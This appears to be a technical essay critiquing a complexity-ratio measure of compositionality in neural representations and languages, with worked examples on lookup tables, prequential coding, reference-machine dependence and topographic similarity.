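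This doesn't change the paper's scores for synthetic data, which come from the programs that generated the data. But it undermines the claim by Elmoznino and colleagues that the parts are intrinsic to Z. It also affects their proposal to make a network more compositional by adding an auto-encoder's reconstruction error to its training loss. An auto-encoder that copies digits has no reconstruction error, so adding that error to the loss would not make the network more compositional.

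### Possible repairs

The tie-breaking rule suggested earlier picks the program with the fewest bits in its sentences. If it also covered near-ties, it would settle the score of the default data at 1.41, but it wouldn't help where copying saves thousands of bits. The rule also relies on the errors following a normal distribution, which Elmoznino and colleagues assume "for simplicity". If f could output any distribution, a program could give every row the same one-word sentence and put all of p′ in the error correction, and every table would score 1.

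Limiting the length of sentences and the size of the vocabulary is more effective. N sentences of M tokens from a vocabulary of |V| words can hold at most N × M × log₂|V| bits, and they can't reduce the rest of the description by more than they hold. Apart from small terms, this means that

C(Z) ≤ K(Z) / [K(Z) − N × M × log₂|V|].

For the 10,000 unrelated vectors, two tokens with 100 options each limit the score to 1.002, wherever the table is stored. But someone has to choose M and |V|, and any spare tokens can carry noise. In the default data, each row needs 16 words. If we allow 32 tokens, the other 16 can each encode the noise in one of the 64 numbers, which raises the score from 1.41 to 1.88 without making the program noticeably longer. With 80 tokens, the spare ones can encode all the noise, and the score exceeds 300. An auto-encoder always has a built-in limit on its tokens, so scores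 from auto-encoders with different limits are hard to compare.

We could instead require f to predict a standard deviation of at least one grid step. Even a perfect prediction then takes 1.4 bits of error correction per number, which adds 89 bits for each row of the default data that the sentences copy. Copying noise is therefore no longer worthwhile. But sentences can still copy the predictions of f instead of the rows, which moves the lookup table from f to the prior and leaves the errors unchanged. The table below shows the effect on C(Z) for a million pictures of the 10,000 scenes, with this minimum standard deviation.

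| Where the program keeps its vectors | Unrelated vector for each pairing | Sum of two part vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics function f | 1.017 | 1.019 |
| Sentence prior p_w | 1.134 | 1.021 |

The total length is almost the same in both rows, but moving the vectors to the prior puts the two layers in the wrong order. Also counting the prior in the denominator would fix this, because the table would then lower the score in either place. Together with the minimum standard deviation, this seems to block both kinds of copying without a limit on sentence length. But a prior that describes a real regularity in the sentences would also lower the score, and the errors make up so much of the denominator that the two layers score almost the same.

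Restricting the form of f is not enough, because the restriction would have to cover the tokens too. Suppose f may only add up one vector per token, where each vector depends on the token and its position in the sentence. It can still decode a number from its digits, because 314 is the sum of 300, 10 and 4. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity Constrained Descriptive Auto Encoding* (2024) reports a related theorem, that no non-trivial notion of shared conceptual information exists without strong restrictions on the representations, the encoder and the decoder. Its measure uses natural-language descriptions instead of arbitrary programs. Like every effective repair above, this means no longer relying on compression alone to identify the parts.

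Fixing the sentences in advance, as in the language-system ratio Cᴸ(Z), blocks the trick. If a caption says "cow, beach", no program can change it to a list of activations. Any vector that a simple rule can't derive from the caption has to come from fᴸ or the error correction, and both are in the denominator. But the sentences must be independent of Z. If a network learned to write them in order to reconstruct Z, they may contain hidden digits.

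### Tables in the weights of a network

Even with fixed sentences, a lookup table can be hard to recognize when f is a neural network. For the two-word language of the 64 objects, a network can have 16 input units, one for each word in each position, with two of them set to 1 and the rest to 0. A hidden unit with the activation

h = max(0, x₁,₃ + x₂,₅ − 1)

then responds only to the sentence "3 5", where x₁,₃ is the input for word 3 in the first position and x₂,₅ the input for word 5 in the second. For this sentence the two inputs add up to 2, and for any other they add up to 1 at most. The unit's outgoing weights can store the object that the sentence stands for, so 64 such units can store any language with 64 sentences. Researchers who describe the feed-forward layers of language models as key-value memories have a similar mechanism in mind, with the incoming weights as the key and the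 outgoing weights as the value. Trained networks usually spread an item over many units, which makes a table difficult to find by inspection.

The network that Elmoznino and colleagues used to predict the objects has two hidden layers of 256 units each, more than enough for such a table. A compositional language doesn't need hidden units, because the first word's weights can give the colour and the second word's the shape. Both solutions can have zero training error, and the network has the same number of weights either way, so we can't use training error or the number of weights to determine whether f is a rule or a table.

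Many languages need both a rule and a list of exceptions. Suppose 58 of the 64 sentences follow the rule, while the other six have their objects swapped among themselves. A network can apply the rule everywhere and use six hidden units to correct the exceptions. For the idealized learner described earlier, the rule takes 48 bits, listing the six exceptions takes 26, and stating how their objects are swapped takes at most another 10. The total of 84 bits gives a Cᴸ(Z) of 4.6, between the 8 of a fully compositional language and the 1 of an arbitrary one. Ren also places mappings with some shared rules between these extremes. You can't tell from the score alone whether the language has a good rule with a few exceptions or a weaker rule throughout.

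A network can also use both a rule and a table to represent every sentence. Suppose the rule supplies 70% of each training vector and units for the whole sentence supply the remaining 30%. The network then fits its training data perfectly, although the rule alone gives vectors that are too short.

### Repeated sentences and prequential coding

Prequential coding can detect a lookup table when no sentence occurs twice, because the hidden units for earlier sentences don't help with a new one. This is why the arbitrary language took 384 bits and the compositional one only 48.

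When sentences recur, a lookup table is almost as good as a rule. Elmoznino and colleagues generated 50 sentences for each object, or 3,200 items in all. If the speaker always uses the same sentence for an object, an idealized learner of the arbitrary language needs 6 bits for the first occurrence and none for the other 49. The total is still 384 bits, but nearly all of them come from the first few hundred items. After that, neither language requires any more bits, so the end of the learning curve can't be used to tell whether the network has learned a table or a rule.

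The numerator must then treat repetition the same way. Describing 3,200 random items without their sentences takes about 19,200 bits. Using this figure as K(Z) would give the arbitrary language a score of 50 and the compositional one 400. The paper avoids this by counting each object only once in K(Z), which keeps the ideal scores at 1 and 8.

Repetition makes the practical difficulties of prequential coding worse. The table shows the expected code lengths for idealized learners of the two languages, with objects in random order. In the last row, every object also has a property, set by a coin toss, that the sentence doesn't mention.

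| How the sender transmits the 3,200 items | Arbitrary language (bits) | Compositional language (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 384 | 48 |
| In blocks of 50, as in the paper | about 550 | about 300 |
| One at a time, with one random bit per item | 3,584 | 3,248 |

In the last row, the arbitrary language takes only 10% more bits than the compositional one, and variation between training runs could easily hide that difference. More repetition would shrink the percentage further.

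Early stopping doesn't solve the problem either. Elmoznino and colleagues set aside 400 items for it, and a random sample of that size contains nearly all of the 64 objects. After six blocks, the network has typically seen all of the objects or all but one. From then on, memorizing the sentences improves its predictions for the 400 items just as much as learning a rule would. The paper's comparison between languages can still be correct, because the early part of the curve distinguishes them, but the number of different sentences matters more than the number of items.

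The paper's experiment with natural languages has a different gap. It uses more than 400,000 image captions, most of which are probably unique, so a table of whole sentences would do badly. But the network that predicts the sentence vectors starts with pretrained word vectors from the same model that produced the sentence vectors. The largest lookup table in the system, which gives each word its meaning, therefore adds no bits to the measured complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the complexity of the rest of the mapping.

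### Holding out sentences and combinations

The most direct way to expose a lookup table is to test the network on sentences it has never seen. Elmoznino and colleagues note that several earlier methods do this with unrestricted neural decoders, and they regard success on new sentences as a proxy for simplicity. *A Comunication Framework for Compositional Generation* (2025) argues that accuracy is an objective measure of success when researchers generate the data from known parts. But accuracy separates rules from tables only when it is measured on new combinations of those parts.

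For the 64 objects, we can number the words from 0 to 7 and divide the sentences into eight sets by the second word minus the first, modulo 8. Each set contains every word once in each position. We then train eight networks from scratch, each on a different seven of the sets, and test each network on the remaining set. Every word in a test sentence appears in the same position in seven training sentences, but never in the same pair.

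A network that has learned the compositional rule gets all 64 predictions right. A table's predictions are guesses, and even if they use the fact that each object has exactly one sentence, they are right only one time in eight. If the language has six exceptions, a network that learns the rule despite them gets 58 right, and its mistakes show which sentences are irregular. A single test set of eight would be much less reliable, because it has a 43% chance of containing none of the exceptions.

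The errors should be measured in bits as well as by accuracy. The network that relies on a table for 30% of each vector will produce vectors that are 30% too short for new sentences. Each vector may still be closer to the correct object than to any other, so the network's accuracy could be perfect. But if the numbers in the vectors are typically around 1 and the noise is 0.01, errors of about 0.3 take roughly five more bits per number to encode than the noise does.

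With longer sentences, a lookup table can escape the penalty even when whole sentences are left out of the training data. Suppose the default synthetic data use a chunk size of 4, with a separate vector for every group of four words. Each chunk recurs hundreds of times in a million sentences, so a new 16-word sentence almost certainly consists of four chunks that are already in the table, and the table predicts its representation perfectly.

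To detect this table, we have to remove every sentence in which one of the four chunks is, for example, "7 2 9 4". Only about 400 sentences in a million are affected, and they can serve as the test set. A table of single words predicts them correctly, and so does a table of pairs if "7 2" and "9 4" still occur elsewhere, but a table of four-word chunks fails. If we instead remove all sentences with "7 2" as the first or second half of a chunk, about 8% of the data, the table of pairs fails too. By varying the size of the missing combination, we can find the size of the stored pieces, which we can't learn from a single value of C(Z).

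The image experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues has a similar limitation. Most of the pixels they held out have neighbours in the training half, so the test is better at detecting memorized pixels than memorized shapes.

Researchers also have to decide how unfamiliar the combinations should be. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) sorts benchmarks by Hadley's (1994) levels of systematicity. At the weak level, the sentences are new but every word appears in a position where the network has already seen it, as in the test with eight sets. At the strong level, words appear in new positions. A language that gives each word a different meaning in each position can pass the weak test but not the strong one, even though it has reusable parts. The weak test is therefore the right one to distinguish rules from tables of whole sentences, while the strong test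 checks whether the rule also treats different positions alike.

Giving a network a separate input for each factor doesn't guarantee that it will generalize to new combinations. Liang, Qian and colleagues point out in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* that many generative models fail to combine known factors into new samples. They study a simple case where a network receives separate x and y coordinates and has to draw a bright spot at that position. The network could learn how each coordinate moves the spot, or it could store a picture for every pair of coordinates in its training data. Testing it on a region of the image left out of training, whose x and y values each appeared elsewhere, would distinguish the two.

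A network can also fail on held-out sentences because it can't learn the language's short rule, just as language models failed to predict a cellular automaton with a simple rule. The test is therefore worth repeating with other architectures before concluding that the language is a table. The test also applies only to the network that interprets the language, not to the speaker that invented it. In the emergent-language experiment, the speaker and the listener trained on all 64 objects, so the results can't show whether the speaker would name a new object by the same rule. Testing this would require leaving some objects out before the language develops.

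## How much the score depends on the choice of reference machine

A lookup table can also be built into the reference machine's programming language, so that one short command replaces millions of bits of description. The invariance theorem, the usual answer to this problem, limits how much an object's complexity can differ between two machines, but that limit doesn't apply to C(Z), which is a ratio of two complexities.

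### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first receives an interpreter for them. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs. Then for every finite string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Müller proves this by simulation in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. Putting the interpreter in front of p gives a program that prints x on U and is c bits longer than p. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than this combined program. The same interpreter works for every program, so c doesn't depend on x. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction, usually with a different constant. The argument also covers K(x|y), because both machines receive the same y.

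Zadrozny appeals to this invariance and contrasts it with Herbert Simon's remark that the complexity of a structure depends critically on how we describe it. The contrast is fair for a single long string, since 1,000 bits hardly matter next to ten million, but Simon's remark is closer to the truth for the ratio.

### Why the ratio is not invariant

Suppose that the sentences stay the same, but a second machine has no command for joining vectors, so the semantics function f needs c extra bits of code. Both K(Z) and K(Z|W) include f, so both grow by c. The part of the score above 1 then shrinks by the factor

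K(Z|W) / (K(Z|W) + c).

In the default synthetic data without noise, K(Z) is 53,506 bits and K(Z|W) is 348 bits, so the score, K(Z) / K(Z|W), is 154. Adding 1,000 bits to each, equivalent to 125 characters of code, lowers the score to 54,506 / 1,348, or about 40.

The same change can reverse the ranking of two representations. Suppose a second table also has rows of 64 numbers, but its sentences have 32 words from a vocabulary of 100, so each word has a vector of two numbers. The sentences and their prior take 212,615 bits, and the word vectors take 1,738. The scores below follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

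| Noiseless representation | 1,000 rows | 1,000 rows, 1,000 extra bits | 1,000,000 rows | 1,000,000 rows, 1,000 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 words, vocabulary of 10 | 154 | 40 | 153,000 | 39,000 |
| 32 words, vocabulary of 100 | 123 | 79 | 122,000 | 78,000 |

The two representations switch order once the extra code exceeds about 115 bits, or roughly 14 characters. The paper's formula omits the code that looks up the vectors and joins them, and this code could easily be that long. Unless we count it, we can't tell which representation is more compositional, even on one fixed machine.

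C(Z) has a further problem, because its sentences come from the shortest program. The invariance theorem compares K(Z|W) on two machines for the same W, but a different machine may have a different shortest program and therefore different sentences. In the earlier example with 64 yes-or-no properties, two descriptions of about 247,000 bits gave scores of 1.90 and 1.27. A machine that shortens one of them by a few bits can decide between these scores. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how much the denominator of C(Z) can change. (The 2026 definition of novel structure has the same weakness, since it depends on which model gives the shortest description.)

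### When more data help

With noisy data, the constant quickly becomes negligible for fixed sentences as rows are added. The errors in the default data add 129.5 bits per row to the denominator, so with 1,000 rows the extra 1,000 bits lower the score only from 1.409 to 1.406. About 760 rows are enough to keep the part of the score above 1 within 1% of its original value.

Without noise, the denominator doesn't grow, and both scores in the table rise in proportion to the number of rows. But the first representation's score still differs by a factor of almost four between the machines, and which of the two representations scores higher still depends on the machine.

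Noise makes the scores less sensitive to the choice of reference machine, but their order can still depend on it. In the default data, the lookup tables for one-word and two-word chunks differ in length by about 6,600 bits, however many rows there are. Both scores approach the same limit of 1.41, so a machine that shortens the larger table by 6,700 bits reverses their order at any sample size.

When the sentences are free to change, adding rows may not stabilize the score. For the default data, the program that copies digits into its sentences is only a few hundred bits longer than the intended one, and this difference stays the same as rows are added. On a machine with a sufficiently short command for copying, the copying program would always be shorter than the intended one, and the score would grow with the number of rows instead of settling at 1.41.

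Researchers have debated the same question about Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more weight to continuations that have short programs. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because the predicted continuation becomes independent of the machine as the sequence grows. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a weaker claim: for two fixed machines and a sequence of length t, at most the t-th roots of the probabilities converge. Taking the t-th root of a probability corresponds to dividing its code length by t, so the average number of bits per symbol converges across machines, but their predictions of the next symbol may still differ. Likewise, the average number of bits per row of Z will converge across machines as the number of rows grows. The ratio then becomes independent of the machine only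 if its denominator also keeps growing with the number of rows.

### Built-in tables and "reasonable" languages

Müller gives an extreme example of a built-in object, a string s of a million coin tosses. A new machine prints s when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the new machine passes the remaining digits to an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is therefore also universal, and every old program becomes only one bit longer, but the complexity of s drops from about a million bits to one.

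We can build a lookup table into the reference machine in the same way. Consider the layer with 10,000 unrelated vectors, one picture of each pairing, and fixed captions that name the object and the background. On an ordinary machine, Cᴸ(Z) is about 1. Suppose a new machine contains the table of 81.9 million bits and can call it with 100 bits of code. Naming the pairings takes 133,000 bits and the call takes only 100, so the score is about 1,330. The layer that adds object and background vectors still scores 1.08. Fixing the captions in advance prevents a program from copying digits into them, but it doesn't prevent us from choosing a machine that contains the table. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 81.9 million bits.

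Elmoznino and colleagues reply that concerns about the programming language are "often overblown". They propose considering only "reasonable" languages, which have no arbitrary primitives for specific objects, and expect the constant to be small for these. This restriction rules out the machine with the built-in table but not the reversal at 115 bits, because a command for joining vectors is useful for many objects and would be reasonable in any language.

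"Reasonable" is also hard to define without choosing a machine first. Müller tried to define it using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. His machine with the built-in string can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, whereas the ordinary machine needs a program containing all of s to emulate his. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each new input bit leads from one universal machine to the machine it emulates after reading that bit. The long-run proportion of time the walk spends at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

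No such long-run proportions exist for the set of all universal machines. Müller constructed an endless chain of slightly modified machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever. Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run proportions, but someone has to choose which set to use.

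He also gives a more general reason for the failure. If we rename all outputs by a computable rule, each machine becomes another machine, but the emulation relations between machines stay the same. A method based on those relations therefore can't single out the original names. Two file formats for the same activations differ by this kind of renaming.

Another approach is to require that a candidate machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. In reinforcement learning, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a bad choice can have drastic consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by weighing all computable environments, and that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

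A renaming that swaps the unrelated vectors for the additive ones would take about 80 million bits to describe, so these results don't show that ordinary programming languages disagree by millions of bits. The reply by Elmoznino and colleagues is therefore reasonable for differences of that size, but it fails for differences of a few hundred bits.

A more practical rule would be to fix the machine before seeing the representation, so that nobody can build the table into it. A machine fixed in advance almost never compresses a random table by many bits, so there is no need to judge whether its commands are natural. The rule still leaves many general-purpose machines to choose from.

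### The learner as the machine

In practice, a neural network and its training procedure replace the reference machine. Elmoznino and colleagues make this explicit by writing the prequential code length as L_preq(D; T), where D is the data and T is the learning algorithm. They acknowledge that estimates of C(Z) may be sensitive to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data.

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to such learners, because an ordinary network can't load an interpreter for a different network. The difference between a learner's code length and the length of the shortest program can grow without limit. For example, the networks that failed to predict cellular automaton rule 30 needed the full number of bits for every new example, although a short program computes them all.

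*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a similar conflict. When critics object that the theory depends on the choice of language, its defenders answer that different choices agree in the long run. When critics object that the theory isn't computable, defenders answer that it can be approximated. They can't use both answers, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal. The same objection applies to anyone who expects more data to remove the machine's effect on an estimated score.

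A small example shows how much an architecture can matter. In two languages for the 64 objects, the first word determines the colour. The second word determines the shape in language A, while in language B the shape depends on the second word minus the first, modulo 8. One idealized learner has the structure of A built in and another has that of B, but neither is given the meanings of the words. A learner whose structure doesn't fit the shapes can only predict them at chance, so it needs 3 bits per object to encode them.

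| Learner | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Expects A | 48 bits, score 8 | 216 bits, score 1.8 |
| Expects B | 216 bits, score 1.8 | 48 bits, score 8 |

A universal machine could switch from one structure to the other with a short instruction to subtract two numbers. Because these learners can't do this, which language scores as more compositional depends on the learner.

The score also depends on the training procedure. Sending the 3,200 items of the emergent-language experiment in blocks of 50 took about 550 bits for the arbitrary language and 300 for the compositional one. Dividing K(Z) = 384 bits by these lengths gives scores of 0.7 and 1.3 instead of 1 and 8. The definition rules out a score below 1, apart from small terms. The estimate falls below 1 because its numerator comes from counting objects and its denominator from a learner, which amounts to using two different machines.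 Estimated values are therefore meaningful only together with the procedure that produced them, although Elmoznino and colleagues consider meaningful absolute values an advantage of the ratio.

Initialization and the optimizer affect how quickly a network learns, and pretraining can affect it far more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting prior knowledge in front of a short sequence, since predictions from a long combined sequence depend less on the machine. Pretraining might similarly make different architectures behave more alike. But the denominator then measures what remains to be learned after the pretraining data, which may already contain most of the language. If those data contain far more English than Japanese, for example, English captions may look simpler for that reason alone. Pretraining also weakens the rule of fixing the machine in advance, unless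 we know that the representation and its sentences weren't in the pretraining data.

### Comparisons that remain safe

A careful report of a score should include:

- the architecture, initialization, optimizer, stopping rule and block sizes;
- any pretraining data, and any part of the network that came from the model under study;
- the number of rows, the precision and the code used for the numerator;
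- K(Z) and K(Z|W) in bits, so that readers can add a constant to each and see whether the result survives;
- the range of scores across several random seeds and architectures.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in algorithmic information theory prove only statements that hold for every universal machine. One such statement is that a table of whole sentences grows exponentially with sentence length, while a table of words doesn't. A comparison of two complexities also meets this standard if they differ by more bits than the combined length of the two interpreters that translate between the machines. The complexities of the unrelated and the additive vectors differ by 80 million bits, far more than compact interpreters for ordinary languages would need.

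For fixed sentences, the difference K(Z) − K(Z|W) is also robust to the choice of machine, which can change it by only a bounded number of bits. It is 53,158 bits for the noiseless default data on both machines above. However, it stays the same if every pair of words has its own unrelated vector, so it measures how much information the sentences give about Z but not whether the semantics function is simple. The ratio penalizes a long semantics function, which also makes it sensitive to a few hundred bits of code.

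For trained networks, the safest claim is that one language is easier than another for a particular learner. To say more, we can choose several learners in advance, take the shortest code any of them gives for each language, and add the bits needed to name that learner. In the example above, both languages then take 49 bits and score 7.8, so the apparent difference between them came entirely from the choice of learner.

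## Agreement with topographic similarity and disentanglement metrics

Estimated scores depend on the learner, so agreement with measures that don't involve one would be reassuring. Several such measures come from research on emergent languages, which neural networks invent to communicate with each other. The most popular compares distances between sentences with distances between meanings. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) compares 35 studies, 26 of which use this measure.

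### Topographic similarity

In a compositional language, similar meanings should have similar sentences. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby turned this idea into a measure in 2006, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural networks. For every pair of objects i and j, we measure how far apart their sentences are and how far apart their meanings are. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two lists of distances:

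ρ = corr[ d_W(wᵢ, wⱼ), d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) ], over all pairs i < j

Ren's four objects make a small example. In code A, the blue box is 00, the red box 01, the blue circle 10 and the red circle 11. Code B swaps the last two, so the blue circle is 11 and the red circle is 10. We can measure the distance between two meanings by counting the attributes that differ, and the distance between two sentences by counting the digits that differ.

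| Pair of objects | Meanings | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 1 for code A and −0.5 for code B. Of the 24 one-to-one codes for these objects, the eight compositional ones score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so a random code scores 0 on average.

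Code B still has a simple rule. Its first digit gives the shape, and its second digit is the colour digit, flipped if the object is a circle. The rule uses the same kind of vocabulary as "left red, different" for the two lamps, which took only slightly more bits than the more natural vocabulary.

The score also depends on how we measure distance. According to Bailey and colleagues, most studies count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into another (the Levenshtein distance). For meanings, they usually count differing attributes or take the cosine between two vectors. Most use a rank correlation, while Elmoznino and colleagues, who call the measure "topological similarity", use the Pearson correlation.

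*Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) shows how much these choices matter. In its perfectly compositional language, each sentence is a copy of the sequence of symbols that makes up the meaning. The score is 1.00 with the two counts used above, 0.38 with Euclidean distance between the meanings, and 0.24 if a measure of overlapping word sequences also replaces the edit count. Euclidean distance lowers the score because 5 is further from 1 than 2 is, while the symbols for 5 and 2 both differ from the symbol for 1 by one substitution.

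### Disentanglement metrics

Another family of measures tests whether each position in a sentence describes a single attribute. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) introduced positional disentanglement, which is based on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For each position j, let c₁ be the attribute about which the symbol sⱼ reveals most, and c₂ the runner-up. The score averages the gap between them over the L positions:

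posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; c₁) − I(sⱼ; c₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

where H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the symbol. In code A, each digit reveals one bit about one attribute and nothing about the other, so the score is 1. In code B, the second digit reveals nothing about the shape alone or the colour alone, so its gap is 0 and the average is 0.5. A related score, bag-of-words disentanglement, ignores order and uses only how often each symbol occurs.

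Positional disentanglement is an adaptation of the mutual information gap, which Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed for the units of a network. The mutual information gap starts from the known factors instead of the positions. For each factor vₖ, it compares the unit that reveals most about the factor with the unit that reveals second most:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of factors. Codes A and B again score 1 and 0.5 if we treat each digit as a unit.

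The two metrics give opposite results on the default synthetic data, even without noise. Each of the 16 words sets four numbers in the row, and any one of the four nearly always identifies the word. The positional formula, applied to the numbers in the row, gives a score of about 1 because each number depends on only one word. The mutual information gap is about 0 because the second-best number identifies the word as well as the best. Elmoznino and colleagues call this kind of representation perfectly disentangled, but of the two metrics, only the positional one supports that description.

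### Sweeps over synthetic data

To compare C(Z) with topographic similarity, Elmoznino and colleagues generated tables and varied one property at a time, with 10 random seeds for each setting. They calculated C(Z) from the known generator instead of estimating it, so the error bars show how much randomly generated tables differ and don't include the error from estimating C(Z) without knowing the generator.

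The values below follow from the paper's formulas and default settings but do not appear in the paper. The paper doesn't specify which distances it used for topographic similarity, so those values are approximations that use the number of differing words and the squared Euclidean distance between rows.

| Property varied | C(Z) | Topographic similarity | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, 1 to 64 words | 1.02 to 2.64 | 0.9 to 0.25 | no |
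| Vocabulary, 2 to 100 words | 1.12 to 1.80 | 1.0 to 0.14 | no |
| Dimensionality, 16 to 160 numbers per row | 2.64 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.6 | no |
| Chunk size, 1, 2 and 4 words | 1.41, 1.39, 1.04 | 0.44, 0.08, 0.00 | yes |

These trends match the paper's, except for C(Z) in the vocabulary sweep. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C(Z) agrees with intuition in every case. C(Z) should rise with sentence length, because longer sentences divide the same row into more parts. Adding dimensions should lower it, because each word's vector becomes more complex without any new combinations.

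Topographic similarity goes the other way in both sweeps because random word vectors are not equally far apart. Under the approximation above, it is roughly

ρ ≈ 1 / √(1 + |V| r)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and r is the variance of the squared distances between word vectors divided by the square of their mean. If all the words were equally far apart, r would be 0 and the score would be 1. Short vectors have a larger r, because fewer numbers contribute to each distance. Longer sentences leave fewer numbers for each word and lower the score, while wider rows leave more numbers and raise it. In these sweeps, topographic similarity therefore measures how evenly the word vectors are spaced, although the rows divide into independent parts throughout.

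The trends in C(Z) also have less to do with semantics than the paper suggests. With the default noise, the errors make up nearly all of the denominator, so for single words

C(Z) ≈ 1 + M log₂|V| / (2.02 D)

where M is the number of words in a sentence and D the number of values in a row. This is the number of bits in a sentence compared with the number of bits of noise in a row. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute the fall with dimensionality to the lookup table, which they describe as the only thing that grows. But by their own formula, each additional column adds about 2,000 bits of noise and only 5 bits to the table.

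In the vocabulary sweep, the paper reports that C(Z) rises sharply and then falls steadily as the vocabulary grows, but with the stated settings the formula gives a score that rises over the whole range and would peak at about 675 words. Without noise, the score would peak at three words for any sentence length, which contradicts an appendix where longer sentences move the peak to larger vocabularies. Noise well below the stated level would reproduce both published results, so the curves probably come from settings other than those stated. If so, the two measures diverge only before the peak.

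The paper also states that topographic similarity is highest with a vocabulary of one word. Topographic similarity is undefined in that case, because all the sentences would be identical and a correlation requires variation. The sweep starts at two words.

Topographic similarity and C(Z) both fall as the chunks get longer, but at very different rates. Giving each pair of words its own unrelated vector almost eliminates topographic similarity but lowers C(Z) by only 0.02. Topographic similarity would be better for detecting idioms in a table of 1,000 rows.

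In the last two sweeps, Elmoznino and colleagues varied the width and depth of synthetic grammars, each from 1 to 4. Width is the number of categories, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, at each level of the parse tree, and depth is the number of levels that have their own categories. Greater width or depth requires more rules, each with its own matrix, so C(Z) must fall. Topographic similarity followed this trend only loosely and varied much more than C(Z) between random grammars. A likely reason is that replacing a word counts as a single substitution whether or not the new word belongs to the same class. A word of the same class changes only one word vector, but a word of another class can also change which matrices apply higher up the tree.

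### Languages that networks invent

Elmoznino and colleagues next estimated the language-system ratio, Cᴸ(Z), for languages that emerged between two networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees an object and sends a two-word sentence, which the listener uses to identify the object. Both receive a reward if the listener succeeds. They usually learn to communicate, but often with an arbitrary sentence for each object.

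Some of the networks also went through iterated learning, in which the researchers periodically reset the weights and trained the new networks on sentences from the previous generation before continuing the game. The procedure and code come from *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020). Bailey and colleagues report that periodically resetting the listener also made languages more compositional in a wider group of experiments, perhaps because each new listener has to learn the language quickly.

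After training, the speaker produced 50 sentences for each of the 64 objects from the earlier examples. Over five random seeds, the languages from iterated learning had much shorter prequential codes than the ordinary ones. Topographic similarity ranked the two groups in the same order. The ordinary languages had a Cᴸ(Z) of 1, which Elmoznino and colleagues interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping.

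The measures agree on the order, but with only two groups to compare, two unrelated measures would agree half the time. Iterated learning favours languages that new networks learn quickly, which is what prequential code length measures, so a shorter code mostly confirms that the procedure worked as intended. Topographic similarity doesn't involve a learner, so its rise is better evidence that the languages acquired reusable parts.

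### What the 384 bits describe

The score of 1 depends on the numerator, K(Z). Elmoznino and colleagues set it to |O| log₂|O|, where |O| is the number of objects. With 64 objects, this is 64 × 6 = 384 bits. They describe Z both as an enumeration of all the objects and as a uniform sample, but these take different numbers of bits to encode.

| Contents of Z | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 64 objects in a fixed order | a short loop |
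| All 64 objects in random order | 296 |
| 64 independent random draws | 384 |
| 3,200 independent random draws | 19,200 |

The denominator comes from a different dataset, the 3,200 pairs of sentences and objects. The appendix on this experiment doesn't explain how the authors matched the two datasets.

Dividing 384 by the prequential code length can't give 1 for an arbitrary language, because even the idealized learner described earlier needs about 550 bits with blocks of 50.

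The authors may have divided the code length by 50, because every object occurs 50 times. But then an arbitrary language that always used the same sentence for each object would score about 35 with the idealized learner. A score of 1 would mean that the network learned almost nothing from the sentences, even though the listener had used them successfully.

This problem affects the interpretation of the score of 1, but not the order of the two groups, since K(Z) is the same for both. Elmoznino and colleagues say their measure improves on topographic similarity because its absolute values are meaningful, while topographic similarity can at best compare languages. But topographic similarity also has two reference points. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) notes that, given suitable distances, languages without reusable parts score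 around 0 and perfectly compositional ones close to 1.

### Captions in natural languages

To compare natural languages, Elmoznino and colleagues machine-translated 414,010 English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. A multilingual model with 278 million parameters turned each sentence into a vector, which served as its meaning. The researchers then estimated how many bits a network needed to predict the vectors from the sentences. They left English out of the comparison because they thought the multilingual model had probably been trained on far more of it.

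The code lengths were nearly equal across languages over three random seeds, with Japanese slightly shorter than the rest. The researchers didn't estimate K(Z) but assumed it was the same for every language, since linguists commonly assume that languages are equally expressive. They set German's score to 1, so the relative scores are inverted code lengths. They conclude that their definition supports the view that all languages are about equally compositional.

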